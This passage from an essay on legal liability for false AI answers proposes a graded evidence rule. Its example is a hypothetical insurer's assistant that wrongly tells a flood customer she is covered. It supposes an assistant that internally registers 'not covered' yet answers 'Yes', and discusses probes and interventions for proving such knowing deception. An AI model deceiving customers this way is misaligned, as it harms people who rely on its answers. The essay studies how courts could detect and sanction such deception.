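However, the danger comes from treating every false answer as a possible lie. A company can owe compensation for an honest error. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about refunds for bereavement fares. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation without anyone having to establish what the chatbot knew. If the flood customer can recover her loss in a similar way, she needs to prove knowledge only when she wants a more serious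 finding, and it is reasonable to ask for stronger evidence then.

### A graded rule for the flood case

The law already requires more certainty when the stakes are higher. Most civil claims in the US must be shown to be more likely true than not, many states require "clear and convincing" evidence of fraud, and criminal charges must be proved beyond reasonable doubt. A graded rule for AI falsehoods could require stronger kinds of evidence, as well as more certainty, as the stakes rise. The version below illustrates such a rule and isn't existing law.

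| What the customer alleges | Possible consequence | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The answer was false and she relied on it | Compensation | The policy, the conversation and proof of her loss |
| The assistant was able to answer correctly | An order to fix or withdraw it | Reruns with edited clauses and differently worded questions |
| The assistant represented its answer as false and gave it anyway | A fine or additional damages | A validated probe reading from just before the "Yes", and interventions showing that the same signal drives the assistant's corrections |
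| The assistant used the exclusion to construct the falsehood | The heaviest penalties | Interventions on the disputed conversation, with full controls, and evidence about the people responsible |

Under this rule, a customer misled by a scripted assistant would receive compensation. Reruns would show that the assistant could quote the exclusion when asked. A probe would detect "not covered" before the assistant said "Yes", and altering that signal would stop the assistant from correcting itself later. These findings would be enough for a fine. But altering the signal wouldn't change the likelihood of the disputed "Yes", so the heaviest penalties couldn't be imposed on the ground that the assistant had constructed a lie.

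If the assistant had misread the clause, the insurer would also owe compensation and might be ordered to fix the assistant. A good probe would read "covered", so the allegation of knowing falsehood would fail. A bad probe might read "not covered" because it was tracking something else. The interventions should reveal that mistake, since altering an unrelated signal would be unlikely to control the assistant's corrections about floods. This protection for honest errors is the main reason to ask for some causal evidence before imposing a fine.

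If the insurer or the developer refused reasonable access, the court could let the customer support the allegation of knowing falsehood with only reruns and other behavioural evidence. It shouldn't relax the standard for the most serious allegation, because a refusal to share weights is very weak evidence of how the assistant produced a particular answer. Proof about the assistant wouldn't be enough for those penalties either. A person or company would have to pay them, so the court would also need the training records, the instructions and the messages of the people who wrote them.

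One objection to requiring causal evidence is that courts don't normally require a particular kind of evidence, and juries can convict people of murder on circumstantial evidence alone. An exception is justified here because more evidence of the same kind may not help. If a probe tracks the assistant's next word rather than truth, a thousand readings from it will all repeat the same error, while one well-designed intervention could expose it.

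Cost is a more practical objection. A customer with a flooded kitchen can't pay an expert for weeks of work, and the sum in dispute wouldn't justify it. Most customers would therefore seek only compensation, which may be all they want. But a regulator with several hundred similar complaints could order access once, validate a probe and test which signals the assistant uses, and then apply those results to every complaint about the same version of the model. For each complaint, it would then only need to rerun the conversation.
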